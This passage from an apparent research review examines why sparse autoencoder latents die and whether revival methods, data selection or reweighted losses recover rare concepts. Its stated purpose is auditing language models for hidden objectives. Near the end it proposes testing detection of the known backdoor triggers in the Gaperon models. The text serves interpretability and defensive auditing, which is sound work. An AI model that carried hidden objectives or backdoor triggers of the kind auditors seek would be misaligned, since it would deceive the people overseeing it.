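In the long run, such a penalty works against weak concepts rather than rare ones, because a latent lowers the total loss whenever its concept's squared length exceeds λ. But the latent first has to learn a concept. It starts in a random direction and incurs the penalty whenever it fires, even on tokens where it doesn't improve the reconstruction. It survives only if training provides enough examples of some concept to turn it towards that concept before the penalty pushes its scores below zero, and examples of common concepts arrive sooner. This is an inference, but it fits a result from Chanin and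 Garriga-Alonso, whose ReLU SAEs had no trouble with dead latents as long as the penalty rose gradually over the first third of training, which gave the latents more time.

Simon and colleagues also blame large learning rates, since one oversized early step can leave a latent dead. Their evidence for this is inconsistent. They attribute death rates of over 90% on artificial data to the learning rate alone, but in describing the same experiment they report that the death rate stays below 6% at every learning rate once the mean has been removed.

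The clearest reason to expect a bias against rare concepts comes from Adam, the usual method for updating a network's weights. It changes each weight by

$$\text{learning rate} \times \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}},$$

where *m* is a running average of the weight's gradient and *v* a running average of the squared gradient. With the usual settings, *m* reflects roughly the last ten steps and *v* the last thousand. If a latent fires after a long silence, *v* is still close to zero, so the first update is about three times the learning rate. The average *m* then takes some steps to fade, and the weight keeps moving in the same direction with no new evidence. In total, a single firing moves the weight by about 30 times the learning rate. A weight that receives the same gradient on every step moves by one learning rate per step.

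At a batch size of 4,096, a concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens appears about once every 2,400 steps, so nearly every update to its latent would be oversized. Simon and colleagues describe earlier work in which such updates, known as stale momentum, immediately made latents stop firing again.

Wang and colleagues tested a version of Adam that updates a latent's moving averages only when the latent has a gradient. In the SAE with a million latents, initialising the latents in high-variance directions had still left many dead. Adding the new optimiser brought the share of dead latents below 1%, so stale momentum had probably killed many of them.

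Some latents that die during training seem to have been useful. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained a relative of the SAE on a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. It describes each token with 16 of 32,768 learned directions, and a second language model uses these to predict the text that follows. Without a loss to keep the directions active, nearly a third of them died in a run of 72 million tokens. Longer training also made the dictionary worse at detecting facts about the user, such as marital status, but not when the researchers added such a loss. This suggests that a dictionary can lose concepts it had already learned when latents die, although facts like these are not rare.

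### Working latents that count as dead

Even a working latent for a rare concept can count as dead if the window is short. If a latent fires on a share *f* of tokens, independently of when it last fired, its chance of staying silent over *W* tokens is

$$(1-f)^W \approx e^{-fW}.$$

The table compares the window of 1 million tokens that Huang and colleagues used with the more common 10 million and with 100 million.

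| How often the latent fires | Silent for 1 million tokens | Silent for 10 million tokens | Silent for 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1 million tokens | 37% | 0.005% | Practically never |
| Once in 10 million tokens | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| Once in 100 million tokens | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| Once in 1 billion tokens | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A detector for a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens would therefore have a 90% chance of counting as dead over the usual window. For concepts this rare, the count of dead latents hardly distinguishes a dictionary with a perfect latent for the concept from one with none.

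A rough calculation shows how many such latents the largest Sonnet dictionary might contain. Suppose that the *n*th most common concept occurs once in *n* tokens, and that the dictionary has one working latent for every concept down to some cutoff in frequency. If the cutoff were at 16.5 million concepts, about 12 million of their latents would fire at least once in 10 million tokens, the number Templeton and colleagues observed, and the other 4.5 million would be silent. On these assumptions, about a fifth of the 22 million "dead" latents would be working, and the rest would be dead in the ordinary sense. The true share of working latents could easily be smaller, because real latents also fire on related text and many concepts have more than one latent.

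Counting again over a longer sample would test this, because latents with a strongly negative shift stay silent in almost any sample, while detectors for rare concepts begin to fire. Simon and colleagues found that their death rates stopped falling after about 100,000 inputs, which suggests that few of their dead latents were just rarely active. But their dictionaries had only 8,192 latents. By the rule from Sonnet, a dictionary of that size would seldom have a latent for a concept rarer than about one token in 8,000, so there were few detectors for rare concepts to find. A dictionary with tens of millions of latents could give quite a different result.

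The window also matters during training, because revival methods act on the latents they mark as dead. Simon and colleagues marked a latent as dead after 256,000 inputs without a firing. A working latent for a concept that appears on one token in a million would be marked as dead in 77% of the gaps between its firings.

### What rarely firing latents respond to

The best-known rarely firing latents, which Bricken and colleagues found in 2023, fired about once in 10 million tokens. They were almost never interpretable, though some rarely firing latents might detect rare concepts. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) adds that most latents in very wide dictionaries ended up in this cluster. It also describes a replication by the researcher Neel Nanda, in which the encoder weights of these latents all pointed in nearly the same direction. Retraining from a different random start produced the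 same direction, but the decoder directions looked random.

Detectors for many different rare concepts would not share one set of encoder weights. Anthropic suggests that these latents never learned a useful direction and made the loss worse whenever they fired, so training pushed their scores down. These SAEs described the neurons of an MLP, a few of which were weakly active on nearly all text. After the SAE subtracted its bias, each of these few neurons contributed an almost constant amount to the encoder's input. The encoder could therefore lower a latent's score on every token by giving them weights of the opposite sign. The weights on all other neurons shrank towards zero, so the failed latents ended up with similar encoder weights.

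Anthropic concludes that the sparsity penalty killed these latents before they learned to represent anything. It calls the finding preliminary, and the SAE design was an early one, but auditors can use the result to sort latents that seldom fire. A latent whose encoder weights nearly match those of thousands of others has probably failed, while one with distinctive weights is worth examining more closely.

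Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found similar failures in artificial data, where they knew every concept. When their BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs used only 15 latents per sample, more latents stayed silent for a million samples, especially in the Matryoshka SAEs. These latents still fired occasionally, but they could not have been good detectors for rare concepts, because even the rarest concept should appear about 500 times in a million samples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take them as a sign that training had settled on a poor solution.

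In Huang and colleagues' dictionary, directions that were active more often generally had better interpretability scores, and many of the dead ones scored poorly. These scores may be too low for directions that detect rare concepts. The researchers explained each direction using the passages that activated it most strongly. If the sample contained no examples of a concept, those passages would be unrelated to it, and even a perfect detector for that concept would look meaningless.

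Latents that rarely fire can still be interpretable. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) trained a Matryoshka SAE with 16,384 latents on MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. A language model explained each latent, then predicted from the explanation alone where the latent would fire. One latent fired on just 159 of 500,000 tokens, or 0.03%. Its explanation was "elevation of the hemidiaphragm", meaning that one half of the diaphragm sits too high, and the predictions had an F1 of 0.97. Only 1.8% of latents scored above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Across all the latents, Bouzid and colleagues found no correlation between how often a latent fired and how interpretable it was.

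A second latent had the same explanation, so a fairly rare concept occupied two latents in a small dictionary. But 0.03% is about one token in 3,000, nearly 4,000 times the frequency of a concept at the 50% threshold for the largest Sonnet dictionary. The scoring also required examples of each latent firing, which excluded any that never fired in the sample. And the SAE's training data came from X-ray reports, where a raised hemidiaphragm is far more common than in web text.

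## Whether resampling, auxiliary losses and codebook resets restore rare concepts

A revival method can nearly eliminate dead latents without adding any rare concepts to the dictionary. What a revived latent learns depends on the signal the method gives it and on the rest of training.

### Resetting codes and latents to inputs

In vector quantization, a common reset replaces an idle code with the encoder's output for an input from a recent batch. The code then matches a real input exactly, so the quantizer will probably select it again. If the reset picks inputs at random, though, a rare group gets new codes only in proportion to its share of the inputs. For a group that makes up one input in a million, the chance that at least one of 10,000 resets lands on it is

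$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000}\approx 1\%.$$

Bricken and colleagues used a weighted version for SAEs, which they call resampling. They ran it at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a million-step training run:

1. Find every latent that has not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on a random sample of 819,200 inputs.
3. Give each input a chance of selection proportional to the square of its loss.
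4. For each dead latent, draw an input with these probabilities and set the latent's direction to that input, scaled to length 1.
5. Point the latent's encoder weights the same way, at a fifth of the average length for alive latents, and set its encoder bias to zero.
6. Clear the optimiser's running averages for every weight that changed.

Step 3 favours inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly, which should include those with a concept that has no latent. If the missing concept triples the loss on its inputs, each of them has nine times the weight of an ordinary input. The chance that 10,000 resets will select an input with the one-in-a-million concept then rises from 1% to about 9%. This advantage disappears quickly when the missing concept adds less to the loss, as the table shows.

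| Loss on inputs with the concept, relative to other inputs | Weight | Chance that one of 10,000 resets finds it |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 | 1.0% |
| 1.1 times | 1.21 | 1.2% |
| 2 times | 4 | 3.9% |
| 3 times | 9 | 8.6% |
| 10 times | 100 | 63% |

These figures assume that all other inputs have the same loss. In practice, some inputs have a high loss for unrelated reasons, which lowers the relative weight of inputs that contain the missing concept. A concept must also stand out from the SAE's ordinary errors, which can be large. A hidden objective that changes the activations only slightly would belong near the top of the table, where weighted resampling is hardly better than a random reset.

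The sample in step 2 also limits which concepts resets can find. It has a 44% chance of containing no example of a one-in-a-million concept, in which case none of that round's resets can find it. For a concept that occurs once in a billion inputs, the sample becomes the main obstacle, because the chance that any of the four samples contains the concept is about one in 300, regardless of the number of latents to be reset.

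### What happens after a reset

Resetting a code to a real input makes sense because a code has to represent a whole vector. A latent should represent one concept, but resampling points it at the entire activation, which combines every concept present on that token. If an activation is the sum of 20 orthogonal concepts of equal length, the latent's new direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.22 with each of them. Training must then separate the rare concept from the other 19, which probably appear far more often.

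The latent also fires on many inputs that don't contain the rare concept. Bricken and colleagues gave it small encoder weights so that it would fire weakly at first and disturb the rest of the SAE as little as possible. But with a bias of zero, it fires on every input that gives it a positive score, including inputs that barely resemble the one it was initialized from. If it fires on a tenth of all inputs, it trains on 100,000 inputs for each one that contains a one-in-a-million concept. Most of these inputs change its weights only slightly, but together they could make it represent something more common.

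If a latent keeps a rare direction, further training can still improve it. After the last round of resampling, training continued for 900,000 steps, which covered about 7.4 billion activations. These would include roughly 7,400 examples of a one-in-a-million concept, but only about 7 of a one-in-a-billion concept.

Repeated resets with a short window create a further bias towards common content. Suppose a quantizer resets any code that goes unused for a million inputs. A code assigned to a group that makes up one in a thousand inputs will practically never go unused for that long. If the group makes up only one in a million inputs, the code has a 37% chance of going unused in any such window and being moved elsewhere at the next reset. Over many resets, codes on rare groups keep being moved until they land on common ones, where they stay.

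The same rule can overwrite a latent that already works. A perfect detector for a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens has a 36% chance of never firing in one of the windows that Bricken and colleagues used. If it existed before the first of the four checks, it would have an 83% chance of failing at least one, and resampling would replace it with a direction from some other input.

Such a detector is unlikely to exist that early, because the SAE has trained on only about two examples of the concept by the first check and eight by the last. The risk is greater when someone keeps resetting latents throughout a long run or resumes training a finished SAE. A longer window makes this mistake less likely but leaves truly dead latents unused for longer.

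### Giving dead latents a gradient

In 2024, Jermyn and Templeton of Anthropic proposed ghost gradients as an improvement on resampling. The method leaves the weights of dead latents in place, computes a reconstruction from those latents, and passes gradients back through it. Simon and colleagues explain that the gradients scale with the exponential of a latent's score, so a latent with a negative score still receives some gradient. The exponential is 0.37 at a score of −1 but only 0.00005 at −10. They suspect this is why ghost gradients did not revive latents whose scores had been pushed far below zero by a large activation mean. The method did help somewhat with latents that died during training under a strong sparsity penalty.

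Gao and colleagues based AuxK on a similar idea. Their SAE first reconstructs the activation as usual, leaving a residual $e = x-\hat{x}$. From the latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens, AuxK takes the 512 or so with the highest scores on the current token and uses them to reconstruct the residual:

$$\hat{e}=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top dead}} z_i\,d_i,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}=\|e-\hat{e}\|_2^2,$$

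where $d_i$ is the direction of latent *i*. They typically add 1/32 of this loss to the main one, which makes training about 10% more expensive.

The residual is a better target for a latent than the one used in resampling, because it leaves out whatever the alive latents already reconstruct. If a rare concept has no latent, most of its direction may be in the residual. The gradient for $d_i$ is $-2z_i(e-\hat{e})$, so each training step moves $d_i$ towards the part of the residual that the dead latents have not yet reconstructed.

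However, AuxK weights missing concepts the same way the main loss does, by $pm^2$, where *p* is a concept's frequency and *m* its length. Revived latents should therefore tend to learn the missing concepts with the highest $pm^2$, which are usually not the rarest. Some of the residual may not consist of concepts at all. Gao and colleagues could predict reconstruction error from dictionary size much better when they assumed that some error remains however large the dictionary is. They think this remaining error may be unstructured noise.

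One detail of the method may put rare concepts at a further disadvantage. Gao and colleagues normalise the auxiliary loss separately on each token, because the size of the errors changes during training. If this means dividing by the token's own squared residual, then every token counts equally, however badly the SAE reconstructs it. With *R* as the squared residual from everything except the missing concept, a latent for that concept would lower the auxiliary loss by

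$$p\,\frac{m^2}{R+m^2},$$

which can never exceed *p*. Under the main loss, a rare concept can make up for its low frequency by being strong. Under this version of AuxK, strength helps only up to a point, and a one-in-a-million concept can't count for more than one part in a million.

The number of dead latents matters too. If a million latents are dead and AuxK uses 512 of them on each token, the average dead latent is used on about one token in 2,000. A one-in-a-million concept appears about once in a million tokens, and over that span the average dead latent trains on roughly 500 other tokens. A dead latent could still specialise in the concept if its score is among the highest only when the concept is present, but a random starting direction rarely has that property.

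AuxK also gives no gradient to a latent whose score is negative, because it sets negative scores to zero before computing the reconstruction. A leaky version could keep a small fraction of each negative score, so that every selected latent gets some gradient. However, zeroing also protects a good detector for a very rare concept, which may count as dead for most of training. If its scores on unrelated tokens are negative, AuxK doesn't change its weights. A leaky version would train it to reconstruct the residuals of those tokens, and it could gradually lose the concept. This can already happen with the standard AuxK in a TopK SAE if the detector's scores on unrelated tokens are positive but too low for it to fire.

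Another option is to push up the scores of dead latents directly, as Huang and colleagues did in their predictive concept decoder. In its simplest form, such a loss is the negative of the average score,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{push}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} w_i\cdot(x-b_{\text{dec}}),$$

and its gradient moves the encoder weights $w_i$ towards the average of $x-b_{\text{dec}}$. This works on latents with negative scores as well, but the average activation says almost nothing about rare concepts. A latent might start firing again and then learn something useful from the main loss, but the push itself gives no indication of what the dictionary lacks.

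The table compares the signals, using a token whose loss is three times the usual amount because a concept is missing.

| Method | What a dead latent or code moves towards | Weight of the badly reconstructed token |
|---|---|---|
| Random codebook reset | The whole vector for one input | 1 |
| Resampling | The whole activation for one input | 9 |
| AuxK, without normalisation | The residual | 3 |
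| AuxK, divided by each token's squared residual | The residual | 1 |
| Direct push | The average activation | 1 |

Neither resampling nor AuxK gives a concept more weight for being rare. Resampling gives the most weight to badly reconstructed tokens, but it points latents at a mixture of concepts. AuxK has a cleaner target but gives those tokens less weight than resampling does.

### How much revival changes what a dictionary contains

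Bricken and colleagues found that resampling lowered the total loss and produced more latents in the mostly interpretable cluster. It also worked better than resetting dead latents to random weights. Their evidence for such training choices was partly anecdotal, and they did not report whether the additional latents represented rare concepts. Resampling also caused sudden jumps in the loss, and training diverged when they resampled too often. To find rarer concepts, they relied on larger data sets, because they expected concepts that seldom appear in the training data to be harder to discover.

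In an experiment on GPT-2 with 2 million latents, Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall in dead latents to the combination of the auxiliary loss AuxK and initializing each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction. The initialization prevents deaths rather than reversing them, so the final number of dead latents does not show how many AuxK revived.

SAEs with similarly few dead latents can differ in quality. "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" compared ReLU SAEs, which were resampled four times, with TopK SAEs, which used AuxK, on GPT-2. The ReLU SAEs had about as few dead latents as the TopK SAEs, or fewer. But the TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better for a given number of active latents, and they generally did better on 61 classification tasks in which a single latent had to predict the answer. This does not show that AuxK finds more concepts than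 resampling, because the two designs differed in more than their revival methods. The tasks also did not focus on rare concepts, covering subjects such as sentiment and the language of a text.

Reviving dead latents also cannot make up for a shortage of examples. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE on GPT-4 needed before its loss levelled off grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where *n* is the number of latents. A dictionary ten times as large would therefore need about 4.5 times as many tokens, or less than half as many per latent. They point out that if this trend continued indefinitely, the number of tokens per latent would approach zero. Their largest SAE was trained on 40 billion tokens, enough for about 40,000 examples of a concept that occurs once in a million tokens, but only about 40 of one that occurs once in a billion.

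### Preventing deaths by centring the activations

Simon and colleagues compared AuxK with mean-centering, which they implemented by setting the SAE's shared bias to the centre of the activations at the start of training. This removes the activation mean before it can push latents below zero. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training. AuxK lowered this to about 25%, where it levelled off, while mean-centering kept it near zero throughout.

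In experiments on artificial data, AuxK mainly stopped latents from falling below zero while the highest scores shrank. It prevented almost all of these falls when γ, the ratio of the mean to the typical variation, was 20 or less, but not at 30. Although AuxK is meant to revive dead latents, it hardly sped up the recovery of those outside the top *k* or those that had started below zero. So even when AuxK greatly reduces the number of dead latents, it may have revived few of them.

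How the activations are centred also matters. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT, 55% of latents started dead without centring. Subtracting the mean raised the share to 89%, because a few tokens with extremely large activations had pulled the mean away from most of the others. Subtracting the geometric median, which such tokens affect much less, lowered the share to zero.

Simon and colleagues also counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had a latent that detected them with an F1 above 0.7. Mean-centering helped at every dictionary size.

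| Latents in the SAE | Concepts found without centring | Concepts found with centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

This is some of the best evidence that avoiding dead latents improves coverage, but the additional latents probably don't explain all of the improvement. If about 75% of the latents in the uncentred SAE with 8,192 latents were dead, roughly 2,000 were alive. The centred SAE with 2,048 latents would have had about as many alive, yet it found 100 concepts, compared with 73 for the uncentred one. This estimate is rough because the SAEs in the table used 16 latents per token, and the death rate may come from SAEs that used 64. Mean-centering also changes what the alive latents learn, because they no longer have to represent a large value that is nearly the same on every input.

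Another result from the same layer shows even more clearly that fewer dead latents don't guarantee better coverage. Rescaling each activation to a standard length reduced the share of dead latents from about 75% to about 20%, slightly below the share with AuxK. But the resulting SAE captured fewer biological concepts than the one with about 75% dead latents.

The 187 concepts are also a poor sample for studying rarity. Simon and colleagues chose them from a list of 833 because latents in an earlier protein model had detected them at least moderately well. This avoided testing concepts that SAEs were unlikely to find, but the 646 they left out may include many of the rarest. Even among these easier concepts, the best SAE missed 60, although almost none of its latents were dead.

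### A full dictionary with the wrong latents

An experiment on a language model shows even more clearly that a dictionary with hardly any dead latents can still lack useful ones. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) trained two kinds of SAE on Qwen3-8B, each with 65,536 latents and AuxK. Both kept at least 99% of their latents alive and explained about 77% of the variance. They differed only in how the encoder computed a latent's score.

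In a standard SAE, the score depends on the length of the activation as well as its direction:

$$w_i\cdot x=\|w_i\|\,\|x\|\cos(w_i,x).$$

A token with a long activation therefore gets high scores from many latents, even those that match its direction poorly. The length has little effect on the language model, which rescales each activation before passing it to the next block. The alternative SAE used the cosine and learned during training how much the length should affect the scores, which turned out to be very little.

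Naihin and Stambler then found the single latent that best predicted the answer in each of eight classification tasks. These latents averaged 66.7% accuracy in the standard SAE and 81.3% in the cosine version. They next matched latents across the two SAEs that fired on the same tokens and had similar directions. When they used only the 8,661 matched latents, the gap shrank from about 15 percentage points to 2. Most of the gap therefore came from latents that only the cosine SAE had learned.

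The other 55,789 alive latents in the standard dictionary mostly responded to the length of the activation vector. About 86% of the times they fired were on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. In a smaller standard SAE on the same layer, which Naihin and Stambler trained for less time and without AuxK, 83% of the latents were dead. The two runs are not directly comparable, but they suggest that AuxK can keep latents active without making most of them detect particular concepts.

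Naihin and Stambler reweighted the loss so that tokens with short and long activations produced equally large gradients, but this closed only 2% to 7% of the gap. Long activations still gave the same latents the highest scores, so those latents continued to fire. This is a problem for revival methods in general, because a latent with a good gradient still has to be selected before it can affect the reconstruction.

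The standard SAE still did better on sentiment, and explanations of individual latents were about equally reliable for both SAEs. Latents that follow activation length may also contain information that the eight tasks didn't test. The largest gains were in detecting languages and programming code, which are common concepts, so the experiment does not show whether the cosine SAE would be better at finding a rare behaviour.

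### Quality tests that leave out rare latents

Some tests of latent quality exclude the rarest latents. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained SAEs on vectors that represent whole medical questions and passages, to explain why a search system returns a particular passage. They described each latent in words and had a language model use the description to predict where the latent would fire. The predictions were better than chance on the training collection and on five others, which means many of the descriptions held real information about where the latents fire.

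But they described only latents that fired on at least five passages and five questions. In a collection of 244,600 passages, this excludes any latent that fires on fewer than about one passage in 49,000. They also required a suitable test text for each latent, and the two requirements together left 2,379 of the 3,072 latents in one SAE. Their scores therefore cover the more active part of the dictionary, and a revival method that added only rare detectors might not change those scores.

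Bouchacourt and Brison's search results also show that adding latents does not always make a dictionary more useful. When they increased the dictionary from 3,072 to 21,504 latents, keeping 128 active per text, search quality on a standard 0–100 scale fell from 59.4 to 57.7 on the training collection and from 71.8 to 64.5 on another collection. A larger dictionary can learn finer distinctions that help reconstruction but make related texts look less alike, though they attribute the weaker results on unfamiliar collections more broadly to excess capacity.

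### The missing comparison for safety

None of these experiments compared how well SAEs recovered rare, safety-relevant concepts with and without revival. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* found that revival helped with artificial concepts, and Huang and colleagues found that it helped with fairly common facts about users. In *SynthSAEBench*, some latents almost stopped activating despite an adapted version of AuxK, but none of its concepts was truly rare.

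Smith and colleagues studied a safety-relevant concept, harmful intent, and found that resets did not help. But the resets were random and the additional training was short, so their result provides little evidence about resampling or AuxK over a full training run.

The Gaperon models that Antoun and colleagues studied would allow a more direct test, because researchers know the triggers and can control how often they appear in the SAE's training data. They could train pairs of SAEs on the same tokens, reviving dead latents in only one of each pair, and compare how well the best latent detects each trigger as it becomes rarer. They would need several pairs, because Antoun and colleagues' results varied greatly with the SAE's settings. If a trigger never appears in the training data, neither resets nor auxiliary losses can train a latent on it. Revival could then help only by adding a latent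 for something related that does appear.

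## Whether changing the data or the loss recovers rare concepts

Revival methods give dead latents another chance to learn, but from the same data and mostly under the same loss. If the data and the loss keep rare concepts out of a dictionary, changing them should help more than revival does. Researchers have tried training SAEs on text about a single subject, giving more weight to inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly, and changing the optimiser so that latents for rare concepts learn as fast as latents for common ones.

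### Training on text about one subject

Selecting the training data can make a rare concept much more frequent. Suppose a concept appears ten times in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, or once in a billion. Selecting 10 million tokens that include all ten examples raises the frequency to one in a million. By the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary would then need about a million alive latents, instead of a billion, for an even chance of including the concept. However, the SAE would still have only ten examples to learn from.

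In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used this approach to train specialised SAEs. They start with a small seed set of texts about the subject and search a large corpus, ideally the one used to train the language model, for similar texts. They then fine-tune a general SAE on the texts they find. Their best simple search method was dense retrieval, which uses a neural network to turn each text into a vector and returns the texts whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as those of the seeds.

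For physics, their seed set had only 9,200 tokens, and the search returned 13.9 million tokens of web text. They compared the specialised SAE with the same general SAE fine-tuned on the whole web collection. They counted a token as covered if it was among the ten tokens that any latent most strongly promotes in the language model's output. The specialised SAE covered a clearly larger share of the tokens that are rare in physics papers, and many of these were physics terms. They plotted the shares but didn't give percentages. Their measure of coverage is loose, since a latent that makes a rare word more likely may represent the whole topic in which the word appears.

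The search method affected how well the SAEs worked on new text. SAEs trained on text found by keyword search did reasonably well on physics papers but much worse on physics questions written in a different format. Training repeatedly on the seed texts had a similar effect, apparently because the SAE learned their template. An auditor with a few examples of a behaviour would face the same risk.

Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether a specialised SAE helps remove an unwanted concept from a classifier. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in its training data was male and every nurse female. It therefore relied on gender, and its accuracy was 24.4% on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession. Turning off the general SAE's gender latents raised this to 76.0%. Using SAEs specialised on 8 million tokens, which the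 researchers retrieved using five biographies, raised it to 88.5%. Most of this advantage disappeared when they also retrained the classifier after removing the latents, with accuracy reaching 89.0% for the general SAE and 89.5% for the specialised ones.

The experiment is weak evidence about rare concepts that nobody has identified, because gender is a common concept and the researchers chose which latents to turn off using labelled data in which gender and profession were independent. In a variation more relevant to dead latents, they kept only 4,096 of the general SAE's 32,768 latents, which shrinks the dictionary as much as if 87.5% of its latents had died. Accuracy on the worst group fell from 76.0% to 48.6%. Fine-tuning the remaining latents on the retrieved biographies raised it to 78.8%, so for this concept, suitable data made up for the lost latents.

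### Later work on specialised SAEs

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained new SAEs only on medical text, about 50 million tokens of exam questions and research summaries. These SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size. A linear function of the activation could also predict less of their residual, which suggests that they missed fewer concepts represented by single directions. Some of their latents represented specific medical concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. But much of the improvement could come from better reconstruction of common medical concepts, or of the questions' uniform format.

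Fine-tuning a general SAE on a narrow domain can make it worse at reconstructing other text. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of a general SAE on a billion tokens of United Nations debates. The share of variance it explained rose to 85% on the debates but fell from 72% to 52% on general text. An auditor who fine-tuned an SAE this way could gain latents for a suspected behaviour but lose others that mattered.

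Their alternative leaves the general SAE unchanged and trains a small second SAE on its residual, using only text about the chosen subject. At inference, the two reconstructions are simply added together:

$$x \approx \hat{x} + \hat{e}, \qquad \hat{e} \approx x-\hat{x}.$$

The second SAE had 1,024 latents, with about five active per token. It raised explained variance from 57% to 72% on chemistry, from 46% to 73% on Russian text and from 69% to 77% on the debates, while results on general text changed by less than 1%. Three such SAEs for different subjects also worked well together, so an auditor could add one for each suspected behaviour.

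The choice of data seems to have mattered more than training on the residual. Koriagin and colleagues also added 1,024 randomly initialised latents to the general SAE and trained only those on the debates. The extended SAE explained 77% of the variance, the same as with the residual method, though with slightly more latents active per token. Both methods trained new latents on relevant text and didn't need to revive dead ones.

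### Giving more weight to badly reconstructed inputs

Even within a single subject, an average loss favours the most common concepts. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried tilted empirical risk minimisation, which replaces the average over a batch of *N* inputs with

$$\tilde{L}_t = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{tL_i}\right),$$

where $L_i$ is the SAE's loss on input *i* and *t* is the tilt. As *t* approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. As *t* grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. The gradient from each input is multiplied by a weight,

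$$w_i = \frac{e^{tL_i}}{\sum_j e^{tL_j}}.$$

Suppose 99 inputs have a loss of 1, and one input with a rare concept has a loss of 5. In an ordinary average, the rare input has 1% of the weight. With a tilt of 1, its share is

$$\frac{e^5}{99e+e^5}=\frac{148}{269+148}\approx 36\%.$$

The table shows how strongly the result depends on the tilt and on how badly the SAE reconstructs the rare input.

| Tilt | Weight of the rare input if its loss is 2 | Weight if its loss is 5 |
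|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 36% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 97% |
| 10 | 99.6% | Practically 100% |

Muhamed and colleagues used tilts of 500 and a billion, which in practice give nearly all the weight to the input with the highest loss in each batch. In a small experiment on children's stories, using an SAE with 64 latents, tilting reduced the error on rare tokens and made the average error slightly worse. On physics text, tilting shifted coverage further towards rare tokens. A language model's descriptions of the latents were also better at predicting where those latents would fire.

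The tilted SAEs had more latents that fire on a wide range of text. Muhamed and colleagues describe this as a trade of precision for recall, because broad latents respond to more rare concepts but are less useful for controlling any one of them. For an auditor, a broad latent that sometimes fires on a hidden objective is better than none, but its label might not include the objective.

Tilting also can't give an input more than all the weight in its batch, so it can raise a rare concept's weight by at most a factor of *N*, the batch size. In batches of 4,096 tokens, a one-in-a-million concept appears in about one batch in 244. Even if it always has the largest loss when present, it gets only about 0.4% of the total weight over a training run. That is far more than one part in a million, but the other 99.6% goes to whatever the SAE reconstructs worst in the remaining batches.

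Much of what methods emphasize when they give hard examples more weight may be noise. *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) warns that outliers often cause unstable training and poor results in such methods. SAEs are particularly exposed to this problem because a few tokens have extremely long activation vectors. If one vector is ten times as long as the others and the SAE reconstructs it with the same relative error, its squared error is a hundred times as large. With a high tilt, the SAE would train mostly on such tokens.

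A common remedy for outliers could also remove rare concepts, because loss alone can't distinguish a meaningless outlier from an input whose concept has no latent. *DORO* (2021) assumes that outliers make up a share ε of the training data, so it ignores that share of inputs, taking those with the highest losses, and concentrates on the hardest of the rest. In the example above, ignoring the 1% of inputs with the highest losses would discard the only one with the rare concept.

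Overlapping concepts can also require a different kind of weighting. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs shrink the values of concepts that share a dimension with many others, sometimes to zero. This can happen even to common concepts, so weighting inputs by rarity wouldn't necessarily recover them.

### Why latents for rare concepts learn slowly

A concept can be missing because the SAE had too little time to learn it, even if the best possible dictionary would include it. Suppose a latent fires correctly on a share ρ of inputs, but its direction *d* is still some way from the best direction *d*\*. Only those inputs contribute to its gradient, so the average gradient is proportional to ρ(*d* − *d*\*). With ordinary gradient descent, the error shrinks at a rate proportional to ρ, so a concept a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as long to learn.

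*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, by Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), proposes to correct this with a natural gradient, which rescales each update according to how much it would change the model's predictions. Changing the direction of a rarely active latent affects few predictions, so the natural gradient allows a larger change. Their method, BeFOND, also replaces the encoder with repeated steps that determine which latents should be active. During these steps, latents with overlapping directions compete to explain the same part of the input.

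Their theorem compares the two kinds of update for a whole dictionary, Φ, whose best value for the current batch is Φ\*. The matrix **E** records how often each latent is active and how often each pair is active together. With a learning rate of η, the dictionary changes as

$$\text{ordinary gradient: } \dot{\Phi}=-\eta(\Phi-\Phi^*)\mathbf{E}, \qquad \text{natural gradient: } \dot{\Phi}=-\eta(\Phi-\Phi^*).$$

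Removing **E** makes every part of the error shrink at the same rate, however rare the concept. With the ordinary gradient, if the most active latent is *k* times as active as the least active one, the slowest part of the error takes at least *k* times as long to shrink as the fastest.

The theorem assumes that the set of active latents is already determined and stays fixed during the update, and that the model's prior over which latents fire, alone and together, matches the batch. Vafaii and colleagues show that an approximate match gives approximately equal rates. But Φ\* also depends on the batch. If a concept appears only once in it, the best direction for its latent is the one that reconstructs that single input, including any noise the other latents leave over, so learning from the example at full speed can also mean learning that noise.

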